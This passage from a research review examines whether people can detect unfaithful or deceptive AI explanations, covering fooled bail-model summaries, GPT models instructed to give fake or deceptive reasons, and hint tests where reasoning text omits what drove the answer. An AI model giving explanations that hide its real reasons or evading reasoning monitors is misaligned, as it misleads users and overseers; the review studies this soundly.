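With three raters, the gap between 3.00 and 2.67 amounts to one point from one rater, so the students rated the sensible but misleading highlights nearly as honest as the ordinary ones. All three gave the uninformative highlights the lowest possible rating, so they could tell that these didn't reflect the model's reasons, but they never suspected gender. People can apparently recognise that an explanation is false without learning what it hides.

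The 0% is less striking than it looks, because the "no" option read "I have no reason to suspect that gender influenced the prediction." Someone who distrusted the highlights and had no other evidence could reasonably choose it. The 66% is also hard to interpret, since the researchers didn't establish which individual predictions depended on gender.

### A summary that leaves out race

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested summaries of a whole model. They asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant a model should use when it advises judges on bail. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to consider earlier jail terms and earlier failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two facts the students wanted.

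They also produced three summaries of this model, each a short list of if-then rules that gave the same verdict as the model for 97% to 99% of new defendants. Lakkaraju and Bastani call this figure fidelity, but it only measures whether the verdicts agree. They prove that agreement can be perfect even when the reasons are wrong. Suppose two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, always have the same value. If the model outputs yes when *x*₂ ≥ 0 and the summary outputs yes when *x*₁ ≥ 0, they always agree, although the model doesn't use *x*₁. In real data, other facts about a defendant can stand in for race in a similar way, though less exactly.

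Of the 47 students, 41 took part in the main experiment. Each saw either the model's actual rules or one of the summaries, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Agreement with the model's verdicts | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|
| **The actual rules** | 100% | 9.1% |
| **Summary with race, gender and the two wanted facts** | 98.9% | 10% |
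| **Summary with none of these** | 97.3% | 70% |
| **Summary with the two wanted facts only** | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten people, so 9.1% is probably one student. Even with groups that small, chance would hardly ever produce a gap as wide as 9% against 88%. The gap between 70% and 88% could easily be chance, so it shows little about whether adding the wanted facts made the summary more persuasive.

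The only hint was that the researchers had warned everyone that the explanations were correlational and not causal. To use it, a student would have had to work out that a list of rules can predict a model's verdicts almost perfectly and still omit what the model uses. The students saw none of the model's decisions, so they had no other way to tell whether the rules left something out. Their answers were sensible given what they had read. They rejected the model when they saw race and gender in the rules and mostly accepted it when they didn't.

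This result differs from those for empty explanations, where the worry is that people ignore the content. The law students paid close attention to the content, and it misled them. A reader who skimmed the summary and distrusted the model on principle would have done better.

Six other students could explore the model by requesting different summaries, such as one showing how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted the model. Six people are too few to establish much, and this remedy works only if the user thinks to ask about race and the tool doesn't hide the answer.

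### Hiding the reason with true information

An explanation can also hide a model's reasons without containing a false statement. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) used a model that predicted whether law graduates would pass the bar exam. It predicted that every Black man would fail and everyone else would pass. It was right 93.7% of the time, slightly less often than if it had predicted that everyone would pass (94.8%).

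The 83 participants each judged eight candidates. One group saw only the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note on who had built the model. A second group also saw accuracy statistics, and a third saw those plus charts of the candidate's scores and short profiles of similar candidates. All the information was accurate, but none of it revealed the rule. For instance, the profiles of similar candidates included their real exam results but not the model's predictions, which would have shown that it always predicted Black men would fail.

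People who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups, and they trusted it significantly more than the group with the least information. In that group, 12 of 28 people wrote that something was wrong with how the model handled race or gender, and fewer did so in the other groups. Only three people in the study partly identified what drove the predictions, and nobody identified it fully.

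Those 12 people are some of the best evidence that users can detect a hidden reason, since they had only eight predictions to go on. The extra information seems to have made detection less likely, perhaps because people believed the other reasons it offered. But Correll and colleagues had no group that saw an equal amount of meaningless material, so the amount of information alone may have had this effect. They also had no group that saw the actual rule, which would have shown how many people object to it when they can see it.

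Even a faithful explanation can fail to reveal the important fact. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, had 350 people judge loan applications with help from a model biased against women. Some participants saw a model that used the applicant's gender directly, while others saw one that used her university and counted a women's college against her. Charts showing how much each fact contributed to the model's prediction helped people notice the unfairness when they listed gender, but not when they listed the university. The bank's honest letter about the postcode has the same weakness if postcode stands in for ethnicity.

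Noticing didn't lead to fairer decisions either. With both versions of the model, people who saw the charts approved fewer women than people who saw only the predictions. Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations may help people rationalise a model's unfair predictions instead of challenging them.

The design of a chart matters too, though much less than leaving race out of a summary. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) compared common ways of drawing feature attributions for biased models in experiments with 818 non-experts. The better people understood a chart, the less they trusted the model, mainly because they saw its bias. Changing only the chart's design to make the bias less noticeable raised trust by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Making the model fairer raised trust by about twice as much.

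### Invented reasons for Eurovision results

Spillner and colleagues' "bogus" explanations, which are plausible but unconnected to any model, seem at first to have had the opposite effect. In their 2023 experiment, 80 people heard clips and read lyrics from ten old Eurovision songs and guessed whether each had finished first or last. They then saw predictions from a supposed AI and could change their answers. There was no AI, and the researchers had set the predictions to be right exactly half the time.

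Half of the participants also read a reason for each prediction. ChatGPT wrote each reason from a randomly chosen part of the lyrics, which it was told to treat as the main influence on the prediction. In one, it praised a line about leaving a dull life behind and added that the singer's "emotive delivery" and the upbeat tempo would help.

| | No reasons | Bogus reasons |
|---|---|---|
| **Switched to the AI's answer at least once** | 10 of 40 | 7 of 40 |
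| **Share of disagreements in which people switched** | 8% | 8% |
| **Switched when their own answer was right** | 9% | 7% |
| **Switched when their own answer was wrong** | 11% | 11% |
| **Median trust score, from −2 to 2** | −0.55 | −0.22 |

Spillner and colleagues report that people who saw the bogus reasons followed the AI less. But this finding rests on a difference between ten people and seven, which could easily be due to chance, and both groups switched at the same average rate. The groups also differed before they saw any predictions. Those who would later get reasons spent longer on their first guesses and got 70% right, against 63% in the other group, so they had less to gain from switching.

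The researchers attribute the low rate of switching to people becoming attached to an answer once they had committed to it. They also think the reasons may not have been persuasive enough. They first thought the reasons had exposed the AI's poor reasoning, but that fits badly with the higher trust scores in the group that read the reasons. Those scores come from only 31 people, so they are weak evidence too.

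The experiment is evidence against the idea that a fluent false reason reliably pulls people towards a system's answer. Based on its data, the reasons probably raised the share of people who switched by no more than about 10 percentage points. They may still have had a smaller effect, and the effect could be larger in tasks where people are less confident in their own judgment.

The comments contain little evidence that participants saw through the AI's reasons. Of the 23 who commented on plausibility, only two called the reasons implausible. Five found them plausible but thought the AI had too little information to predict well. Participants knew that the AI had only the artist's name, the country and the lyrics, yet nobody pointed out that some reasons mentioned the singer's delivery. Two people concluded that the AI must have analysed the melody or the instruments. One person noticed that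 reasons for different songs contradicted each other, which is a clue to unfaithfulness.

### A language model with instructions to lie

In *Why Would You Suggest That?* (Sharma, Siu and colleagues, 2024), by contrast, false reasons did lower trust, but only when people could compare them with other explanations. The researchers asked 99 people to imagine they were reporters choosing headlines with the help of AI assistants. GPT-3.5 wrote most of the headlines and justified them in different ways. In two conditions, the researchers told it to give a fake explanation that differed from the logic it had followed.

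When people rated each response on its own, the type of response made no significant difference to trust (p = 0.60). Most people trusted every type, including the fake explanations, with ratings close to 4 out of 5. Because everyone rated every type, the study would probably have detected a moderate difference. When people then ranked several responses by trustworthiness, they put the fake explanations clearly below the ordinary ones.

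Readers may have identified the misleading replies because they were worse pieces of writing. This is a simpler explanation than the one Sharma and colleagues suggest, which is that people can identify such replies when they have others to compare them with. In one condition, GPT-3.5 had to justify its headline by referring to a set of unrelated articles. Readers could see that such a justification was irrelevant without knowing how the model worked, and in their comments they named irrelevant information as a reason for distrust. In the other condition, the model had to avoid its supposed real logic. The obvious reason for a headline is what the article says, so the model probably gave a weaker reason when told to give a different one.

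The rankings are also weak evidence that readers weren't reacting to dishonesty itself. Readers ranked the fake explanations above a response that gave no reason and only announced that it came after deep thought. If they had recognised the explanations as lies, they might have preferred no explanation, though some people found the announcement itself off-putting.

Sharma and colleagues did not check which explanations were false, and they acknowledge assuming that the ordinary ones were accurate. Language models' explanations of their own behavior do contain some information. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether such explanations helped other models predict what a model would do in similar cases, and found that they corrected between 11% and 37% of the wrong predictions. But it tested newer models than GPT-3.5, and it also gives examples of seriously misleading explanations,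 such as one for a choice about pedestrians that no longer held when their genders were swapped. A model instructed to invent a false reason may also give a true one by accident, because it may be unable to identify what produced its headline. Sharma and colleagues compared explanations written under honest and dishonest instructions, and these may not differ much in faithfulness.

### Acceptance and judgments of faithfulness

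Most of these researchers asked people what they thought of the system or watched whether people followed it. Only Pruthi and colleagues asked directly whether an explanation captured the model's reasons, and they asked three people. Correll and colleagues came close by asking for written comments on the model. Outside this group of studies, *Deceptive AI Explanations* (2020) reports a larger direct test, with 140 people.

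Willingness to use a model is a poor measure of whether someone judged its explanation to be accurate. A law student who would deploy the bail model may have decided that the summary was accurate, or she may never have considered the question.

Spillner and colleagues planned to test whether people could tell bogus reasons from equally plausible genuine ones, but their next study, *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), tested different ways of presenting feature attributions instead.

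## Can readers tell which parts of a language model's reasoning produced its answer?

Reasoning text can run to hundreds of sentences of calculations, doubts and second attempts, which gives readers far more to examine than a few highlighted words. A careful reader might hope to find the sentences that led to the answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that reasoning text also makes people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers.

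### Planting a hint

Researchers can test whether reasoning text leaves out a cause of the model's answer by adding that cause to the prompt themselves. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that favours a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint is probably why, and the researchers check whether the reasoning text mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces this method to Turpin and colleagues (2023). Chen and colleagues (2025) applied it to reasoning models, which developers train to write long reasoning text before answering. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning text 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

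Young repeated the test on 12 models and collected 10,276 answers that had switched to the hinted option. According to an LLM judge, the reasoning text acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. Among the hints, the rate was lowest (35.5%) for the one saying that the model had chosen the same option in an earlier conversation. These figures depend heavily on the counting method. A second method, which searched for key phrases and sent only unclear cases to other LLM judges, put the overall rate at 82.6%. For the hint that gave a professor's opinion, the two methods gave 53.9% and 97.3%. The first judge had to decide whether the reasoning relied on the hint, while the phrase search counted any mention of it.

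Someone who reads only the final answer will learn much less. In a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers.

*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) reports a much lower rate, with hints mentioned in 20.7% of trials. But this figure includes trials in which the hint had no effect on the model's answer, and leaving out the hint in those trials isn't unfaithful.

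Newer models still follow some hints without acknowledging them. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. When the hint simply stated a wrong answer, GPT-5.5 chose that answer without acknowledging the hint 38 percentage points more often than it chose the same answer with no hint. For two other models, the difference was only 3 points.

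Other hints required a calculation. To follow one, the model had to convert the letters X and D to 23 and 3, add them, and use the remainder after dividing by 4 to find the option. Most models rarely followed these hints without disclosing it. They may have needed to write out the calculation, which would have revealed the hint, or been less willing to follow a hint they had to work out. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of them, but nearly always disclosed this in its text.

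In everyday use, a document the user has never seen may influence a model's answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies...*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models information about a person's preferences, such as their political views, and asked questions on which the models didn't otherwise take a firm position. Among answers that matched the preference, the reasoning text included an explicit decision to tailor the answer less often when the information came from a software tool than when it was in the user's message. Such decisions also appeared less often when the model had to infer the preference from raw emails or browsing history than when a summary stated it. Both differences held for all 15 models.

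The problem may be getting worse in some leading models. OpenAI reports that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models (Davies and Bearman, 2026, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*). Davies and Bearman found that no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests.

In the hint tests, software checked the reasoning text for a hint that was known in advance. A human reader usually doesn't know what to look for.

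### Which sentence mattered?

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested people on a more basic skill, which is identifying the earlier sentence that a later one depends on. They call each sentence a step. One step causes a later step if removing it, and leaving everything else in place, makes the model write something with a different meaning. In their notation, slightly simplified, step *c* causes step *t* if

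M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁) ≉ M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁ without s꜀)

Here M is the next sentence the model writes, q is the question, each s is a step, and ≉ means "differs in meaning from". The definition excludes the step just before the target, because the model would write that step again if it were removed.

The researchers made the models always choose the most probable next word, so any change came from the removal rather than chance. An LLM judge rated from 0 to 10 how similar the old and new sentences were. A rating of 2 or less counted as a change, and 8 or more as no change.

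They took their material from DeepSeek-R1's and Qwen-3's reasoning on 15 simple school maths problems. In one, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the question is how many metres he runs in total. Partway through the reasoning comes the sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters." Participants had to choose which of four earlier sentences had caused it:

- **A:** a remark that James is doing sprints
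- **B:** a restatement of the problem, including the 60 metres
- **C:** "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
- **D:** a suggestion to start by understanding the components

They also saw how the model would have continued without the right sentence: "So first, maybe I should find ..."

The right answer is C. Without it, the model goes on to plan the calculation and doesn't restate the length of a sprint at that point. B is the natural choice because it is the only option that contains the number 60, but the model can also get that number from the question.

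Eighty people answered 50 questions like this one. All were native English speakers with at least a bachelor's degree, and the best scorers earned a bonus. They were right 29.0% of the time on average, compared with 25% for guessing. Individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%. People who spent longer on a question did no better, and neither did those with a scientific background, a master's degree or more experience with AI. But nearly everyone scored so close to chance that there was little variation for these factors to explain.

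The average combines two very different scores, 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and 20.9% on Qwen-3's. The Qwen-3 score is about five standard errors below the guessing rate, so people must have shared some wrong ideas about which sentences mattered rather than simply guessing. The difference between the models may partly reflect the choice of questions, since there were only about 25 for each model. The small overall advantage over guessing is uncertain for the same reason. If accuracy varies by about 25 percentage points from question to question, a new set of 50 questions could easily move the average by three or four points.

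On half of the questions, at least 50% of the participants chose the same option for how the reasoning fitted together, and that option was wrong more often than right. The body of the paper gives its accuracy as 40%, or 10 of 25 questions. The abstract gives 42%, which isn't possible with 25 questions.

### What the low score means

Levy and colleagues call the result a universal failure and conclude that people shouldn't take reasoning text at face value. The advice is sensible, but the experiment supports a narrower claim about why people failed.

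Readers probably expect a sentence to matter because of the information it contains, but in an easy arithmetic problem the same information often appears several times. If two sentences both mention the 60 metres, removing either one may change nothing, in which case neither counts as a cause by this definition, even if the model draws on both. A participant who chose B may have had a reasonable idea of how the model keeps track of the number and still got the question wrong.

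The test also covers only the next sentence, not the final answer. Both models solved all 15 problems, so without C the reasoning would very probably still have reached 540 metres by a slightly different route. A reader could fail to predict such changes and still know which facts and calculations the answer depends on. Levy and colleagues chose easy problems so that people could follow the reasoning. They expect similar results on harder material but haven't tested this.

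### Steps that change the likely answer

A measure by Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, is closer to what a reader wants to know. They stop the reasoning at a given point, let the model finish it 50 times, and count how often it reaches its original answer. They then do the same after the next step. The importance of the step, which they call its advantage, is the difference:

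A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the chance that the model reaches the original answer from the text so far, and Q(s, a) is that chance after it adds step *a*. A step counts as consequential if the researchers are at least 95% sure that it changed this chance by more than 10 percentage points.

The wording of a sentence in a model's reasoning may not show whether that sentence affected the answer. In one sentence of its reasoning on a geometry problem, a model suggested that it may have set up the problem incorrectly. In another, it suggested an error in the coordinates of point A. Both look like routine self-checks. The first had no effect on the chance of reaching the final answer, but the second raised it from about 52% to 94% because it uncovered a wrong sign.

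Du and colleagues then tested whether LLM judges could find the consequential steps by reading the text. In the main test, only 1.8% of the steps were consequential. The judges did better than chance, but far worse than a perfect judge could have done given the noise in the measurements. Judges the researchers had trained for the task did better. The table shows how many of the steps they ranked in the top 0.5% were consequential.

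| | Final answer wrong | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained judges** | 55–60% | 8–16% |
| **Approximate limit set by noise** | 61% | 72% |

The step that determined the answer may be easier to find when the answer is wrong, because a model often gives a wrong answer abruptly at the end and a judge can learn to flag that sentence. The judges usually failed to find the step when the answer was right.

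These judges were fairly small, with at most 32 billion parameters, and larger ones did better before training, so much stronger models might recover more. But size made little difference among the trained judges, and Du and colleagues suggest that the text may not contain much of the needed information. If so, people would struggle too, but nobody has tested them on this task.

A sentence can be a cause under one of the two definitions but not the other. In an example from Du and colleagues, a model has to evaluate one part of a logical expression before it can answer. That step is necessary, but its advantage is zero if the model would almost certainly have got it right anyway. On the sprint problem, every sentence probably has an advantage near zero because the model would nearly always reach 540. The best answer to "Which of these sentences produced the answer?" may then be "none of them",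 which Levy and colleagues' participants could not choose.

*Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (2025) uses a third definition. The researchers adjust the model's weights to make it forget the content of one step, then measure how much its prediction changes. In a user study with 100 examples, people rated how well a step supported the answer. The correlation between their ratings and the measured effect was only 0.15, rising to 0.27 when the researchers excluded steps whose removal had made the original answer more likely. Participants were rating support, not trying to identify causes, so the study tests plausibility more than detection. Still, under two different definitions of a cause, people's sense of which steps matter was a poor guide to which steps affected the answer.

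### Influences that the text leaves out

Tracing a model's reasoning steps is a different skill from noticing a hidden influence on its answer. A reader who does badly on Levy and colleagues' test could still notice that an argument for a wrong answer is strained, and one who follows every step correctly could miss the influence of a hint that no step mentions.

Du and colleagues also used their measure to test the effect of hints. A small model read 100 accounts of personal conflicts and judged whether the writer was in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of its reasoning texts contained at least one consequential step. With a hint about the verdict, only 15% did. The hint had usually settled the answer before the reasoning began. In those cases, a reader looking for the deciding sentence would find none, even if some sentences mentioned the hint.

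Whether a reader could detect a hidden hint depends on how it affects the reasoning. *Thought Branches* (2025) raises two possibilities. A hint might cause an obviously illogical step or introduce a slight bias that builds up over many sentences. A careful reader might catch the illogical step but miss the bias, because each sentence may look reasonable.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability? Chain-of-Thought Can Be Faithful without Hint Verbalization* (2025) argues that failing to mention a hint doesn't make the whole text unfaithful. The steps that do appear may still have influenced the answer, and making the model forget one of them may change the answer. This is a fair objection to treating hint tests as a complete measure of faithfulness. But someone who wants to know why the model chose B still needs to be told about the professor's hint.

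Reasoning that a model writes to justify a known answer can look much like reasoning that finds the answer. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) compared the two in seven models. Each model either solved a maths problem or received the correct answer and had to justify it, so both kinds of text ended with the same answer. In five of the seven models, programs that used only surface features of the text could barely distinguish the two kinds. Programs with access to the models' internal activity did better. People might also do better than the programs limited to surface features, because people read for meaning, which those features may not capture.

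No published study seems to have tested whether people can tell when a model's reasoning leaves out something known to have influenced its answer. The closest studies test an easier judgment or have no independent record of what caused the answer. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026), three annotators judged whether a model's answer was consistent with its reasoning, and all three agreed on 554 of 600 examples. This suggests that people can reliably spot a visible mismatch, such as reasoning that supports B followed by the answer C. A hint that the reasoning doesn't mention usually produces no such mismatch, because the reasoning still leads to the hinted answer.

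*FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing whether readers can recognise unfaithful reasoning. Two experts in language models labelled more than 1,000 reasoning texts as faithful or unfaithful and reached close agreement after discussing difficult cases. But they had no record of what had produced each answer and relied on signs such as skipped steps and one-sided explanations. The researchers treated their labels as correct. The experts' agreement shows that they applied the same criteria, but not that those criteria identify unfaithful text.

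The experts labelled 52% of the texts with wrong answers as unfaithful, compared with 23% of those with right answers. Models may produce unfaithful reasoning more often when they are wrong. The experts may also have looked more critically at reasoning that ended in a mistake, or mistaken bad arguments for unfaithful ones. Telling these explanations apart would require an independent record of what caused each answer.

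Researchers could run a better study using material from existing hint tests. They could collect texts in which a model followed a hint without mentioning it, and mix in texts in which it reached the same answers without a hint. Readers would then try to pick out the hinted texts, and their hits and false alarms would show whether they can detect the omission. Readers shouldn't see the hints, or they could check whether the answers matched them. Many real users don't see the hint either, for example when an AI assistant has picked up a preference from an email they never opened.

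## What happens when a persuasive explanation supports a wrong answer?

Someone who only wants to know whether B is the right answer can check the argument for B against what she knows about the subject, even if she never discovers that a professor's hint produced the answer. The danger is that a convincing argument will persuade her of something false, as when true but one-sided facts persuade a loan officer to uphold a mistaken rejection.

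Faithfulness matters much less here. In most of these experiments, the researchers chose the AI's answers themselves and then wrote the supporting reasons or had a language model write them, so there was no real computation for the reasons to misstate.

### Reasons for false headlines

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing*, ran the largest of these experiments. Their 1,192 participants each judged 20 statements, either news headlines or trivia, on a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each judgment, an AI labelled the statement true or false, and the participant could change the rating. The label was wrong about half the time. Half of the participants also saw a reason for each label.

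The researchers generated the reasons by asking GPT-3 to complete the sentence "This is TRUE because" or "This is FALSE because". One headline correctly reported that Newsmax, an American news channel, was planning to expand. GPT-3's reason for calling it false was that Newsmax had just announced a restructuring to cut its costs and debts.

The table gives average final ratings, calculated from the team's regression.

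| | Correct label | Correct label and reason | Wrong label | Wrong label and reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **False headline** | 1.68 | 1.61 | 2.39 | 2.64 |
| **True headline** | 3.62 | 3.77 | 2.61 | 2.36 |
| **False trivia** | 2.29 | 2.27 | 3.48 | 3.47 |
| **True trivia** | 3.81 | 3.90 | 2.43 | 2.25 |

Most of the harm came from the labels. Calling a false headline true instead of false raised belief in it by 0.71 points, and adding reasons widened this gap to 1.03 (p = .009). For true headlines, reasons widened the gap between correct and wrong feedback from 1.01 to 1.41. Deceptive reasons lowered belief in true headlines by about 0.25 points more than wrong labels alone. The paper's text suggests a further drop of 0.72, but that number is an interaction term in the regression. People who saw only wrong labels believed true headlines slightly more than false ones, but people who also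 saw reasons believed the false ones more.

The title's claim that deceptive systems convince people more than honest ones has weaker support. Deceptive reasons changed ratings of false headlines by 0.68 points on average, and honest reasons by 0.39. But people must have started at about 2.0 for these headlines, so an honest reason could lower the rating by only one point, while a deceptive one could raise it by three. As a share of the possible change, honest reasons moved people more. For true headlines, deceptive reasons moved people more even by this measure, but wrong labels without reasons also seem to have moved people more than correct ones. People may just be more willing to doubt a true headline than to believe it.

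For trivia, adding reasons to the wrong labels made no significant difference. The labels alone shifted ratings by more than a point, and Danry and colleagues suggest that people have too little invested in trivia to need persuading. Also, someone who has no idea how many lifts the Empire State Building has can't check the AI's answer against their own knowledge.

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, later published the experiment with a focus on the 589 people who judged headlines. They emphasise that people were less persuaded by illogical reasons. The researchers called a reason valid if its truth would guarantee that the label was right. One invalid reason given to support a made-up story that the Biden administration had begged Donald Trump for the nuclear codes was that Trump's campaign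 had accused Biden of hiding from his record. When the headline was false, invalid deceptive reasons produced less belief than valid ones (β = −0.35, p = .02). When the headline was true, validity made no significant difference.

Danry and colleagues conclude that teaching people logic could protect them from deceptive explanations. Their evidence is weak, because each headline had only one deceptive reason, so the effect of the reason can't be separated from the effect of the headline. Of the 11 false headlines, four had valid deceptive reasons and seven had invalid ones. The seven included a report that the former vice-president Dick Cheney had been hanged at Guantánamo Bay, which few people would believe whatever reason came with it. The regression table also covers all 11,780 headline judgments, and about half came from people who saw no reasons.

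The researchers measured reflective thinking with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer, which test whether people stop to check their first thought. People who did better on the puzzles were not significantly harder to mislead. People who said they knew more about a headline's topic were, if anything, more persuaded by deceptive reasons for false headlines (p = .02), though not significantly so for true ones. The researchers suspect that overconfidence explains this, but it was one of many such tests, and they did not check what participants actually knew.

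GPT-3 was the most advanced language model available when the team ran the experiment, but it is now several generations old. Many of its reasons are clumsy or barely relevant. A current model's reasons would probably add more to the effect of a wrong label than GPT-3's did, at least for headlines.

### Wrong answers to exam questions

In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) used a newer model, Llama 3.3, to write explanations for answers to multiple-choice questions in medicine, law, mathematics and other subjects. Each of their 205 participants saw 40 questions with an AI's answer and explanation, and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7. Ten answers were right. The other 30 were wrong and came with explanations designed to persuade. After each rating, participants said what they had mainly based it on, such as the explanation, their own knowledge or their trust in AI.

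About 65% of the time, people said they relied on the explanation, and in those cases they trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones (4.53 versus 4.59). Fan and colleagues present this as their main finding, but it probably exaggerates how easily people were fooled. People who recognise an answer as wrong will usually say they relied on their own knowledge, so this comparison leaves out their ratings. Across all the ratings, trust was 0.37 points higher for right answers, so people could tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent.

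They did much better when they credited their own knowledge, with average trust of 5.76 for right answers and 4.47 for wrong ones. But people who relied on the explanation trusted wrong answers only slightly more, at 4.53. Knowledge seems to have helped mainly by making people more confident in right answers. This is still useful to someone choosing which answers to act on, but it's weaker protection than the researchers' account suggests.

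The same distinction applies to people who strongly trusted AI before the study. Fan and colleagues count them among the most vulnerable because they rated wrong answers fairly highly (4.61). But they rated right answers 5.78, and this gap of 1.17 points was larger than in any other trust group. They gave high ratings overall but still distinguished right answers from wrong ones well. Judged by the gap, people aged 18 to 24 look more vulnerable, since they rated right answers only 0.14 points above wrong ones. The gap was 1.07 points among people over 65, but the study included few of them.

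The study had no group that saw wrong answers without explanations, so it is unclear whether the explanations kept trust up or people would have been just as willing to trust a bare answer, as they were with trivia. Participants never had to choose an answer themselves, so the study measured trust in the answers, not reliance on them.

### Charts that should have exposed the error

An explanation could also help people catch a wrong answer by showing where the system went wrong. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues designed charts for this purpose in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*. In 2022, they asked 218 people to rate how well six applicants suited a job as an insurance and finance clerk. Participants read each applicant's CV and saw a suitability score, supposedly from an algorithm. For three applicants, the score matched the judgment of graduate students in organisational psychology.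 For the other three, it was 40% too low.

Half of the participants also saw a bar chart showing how five facts, such as work experience and English skills, had raised or lowered the score. When the score was too low, the researchers shifted the bars downwards as well. In one chart, the final grade counted heavily against an applicant whose CV showed an above-average grade, so anyone who compared the chart with the CV could see that something was wrong.

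People partly noticed the bad scores. They found them less expected than the accurate ones and trusted them less. Their own ratings were also further from the bad scores (27 points out of 100) than from the accurate ones (15 points). The charts made people feel that they understood the algorithm better, but did not make the bad scores any more surprising. People who saw charts also stayed closer to the bad scores than people who did not, by about a third of a standard deviation (p = .003). The charts made no significant difference for accurate scores.

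Hunsicker and colleagues had predicted that the charts would help people notice errors. They suggest that the mere presence of an explanation convinced people, which would make the charts a kind of placebo. But the charts' content also supported the low score. The negative bars listed the applicant's supposed weaknesses, and someone who didn't check them against the CV could reasonably take them as evidence. The researchers would have needed a group with meaningless charts to tell whether the charts' presence or their content persuaded people.

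### Right answers with bad explanations

A bad explanation of a right answer carries different risks. People may reject the advice, or accept it and learn something false.

*Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) tested both possibilities with 160 people who classified buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Participants classified six photographs alone, then 12 more in one of four conditions, and finally another six alone. GPT-4o supplied the advice, and the researchers made sure it was always right. The incorrect explanations mentioned features visible in the photograph but described the characteristics of a different style.

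| | No AI | Advice only | Correct explanation | Incorrect explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy on the 12 photographs** | 60.8% | 87.9% | 92.5% | 86.0% |
| **Accuracy afterwards, alone** | 51.3% | 65.4% | 72.5% | 63.3% |
| **Change since the first test, in points** | −2.9 | +13.8 | +13.7 | +11.2 |
| **Score for describing the styles** | 57.2% | 62.4% | 60.0% | 54.6% |

While they had the AI's help, people shown incorrect explanations were significantly less accurate than people shown correct ones (p = .021). But they were about as accurate as people who got only the advice, so the bad explanations didn't lead many of them to reject the advice. They also trusted the AI about as much, on average, as people shown correct explanations, which suggests that few of them noticed anything wrong.

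Spitzer and colleagues' data don't support the claim in their abstract that incorrect explanations impaired people's ability to do the task later. The nine-point difference in the final test was not significant (p = .085), and most of it was there from the start. Subtracting each group's improvement from its final score gives starting scores of about 59% for the group with correct explanations and about 52% for the group with incorrect ones. Both groups improved by similar amounts. The initial difference may also account for some of the difference in accuracy while participants had help.

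The evidence that incorrect explanations affected people's understanding is better. At the end, participants described each style in their own words, and a language model graded the descriptions. Those who read incorrect explanations scored lower than those who saw only the advice (p = .046), but not significantly lower than the other two groups. People can apparently learn to recognise a style from correctly labelled examples while picking up a false idea of what defines it.

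Spitzer and colleagues took their definition of an incorrect explanation partly from a 2024 experiment by Morrison and colleagues, in which 136 people identified birds with an AI's help. Spitzer and colleagues say that incorrect explanations misled people who knew little about birds into relying on the AI inappropriately, which could mean rejecting correct advice as well as accepting wrong advice.

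In *Explanations considered harmful*, Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues focus on why people reject good advice. They use the term "XAI halo effect" for cases where a bad explanation makes people distrust a correct answer. The opposite error, accepting a wrong answer because its explanation looks good, was already called the "white-box paradox".

In one study, 22 master's students in artificial intelligence received 19 logic puzzles with answers from a simulated chatbot. Thirteen of the answers were right, and six of those came with misleading explanations. In one puzzle, the chatbot correctly picked "flowers" as the odd word out but explained that the other words were colours, when they were actually names of flowers.

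The students were significantly less accurate when a right answer came with a misleading explanation (p < .001). If we picked one student's score at random from each condition, the score with good explanations would be higher 79% of the time. The students' confidence in their answers did not differ significantly between the two conditions (p = .086), which Cabitza and colleagues take as a sign that the students hadn't realised the explanations were misleading.

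That reading fits poorly with the halo effect, because the effect requires people to notice a fault in the explanation. But a student who saw that the words were flowers and not colours might well have rejected the chatbot's answer and felt sure of her own, so confidence in the final answer can't show whether she noticed the fault. The misleading explanations also came with different puzzles from the good ones, and if those puzzles were harder, that could explain some or all of the drop in accuracy. The researchers call the study exploratory, and it shows at most that the halo effect is possible.

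### Logic, prior knowledge or fluency

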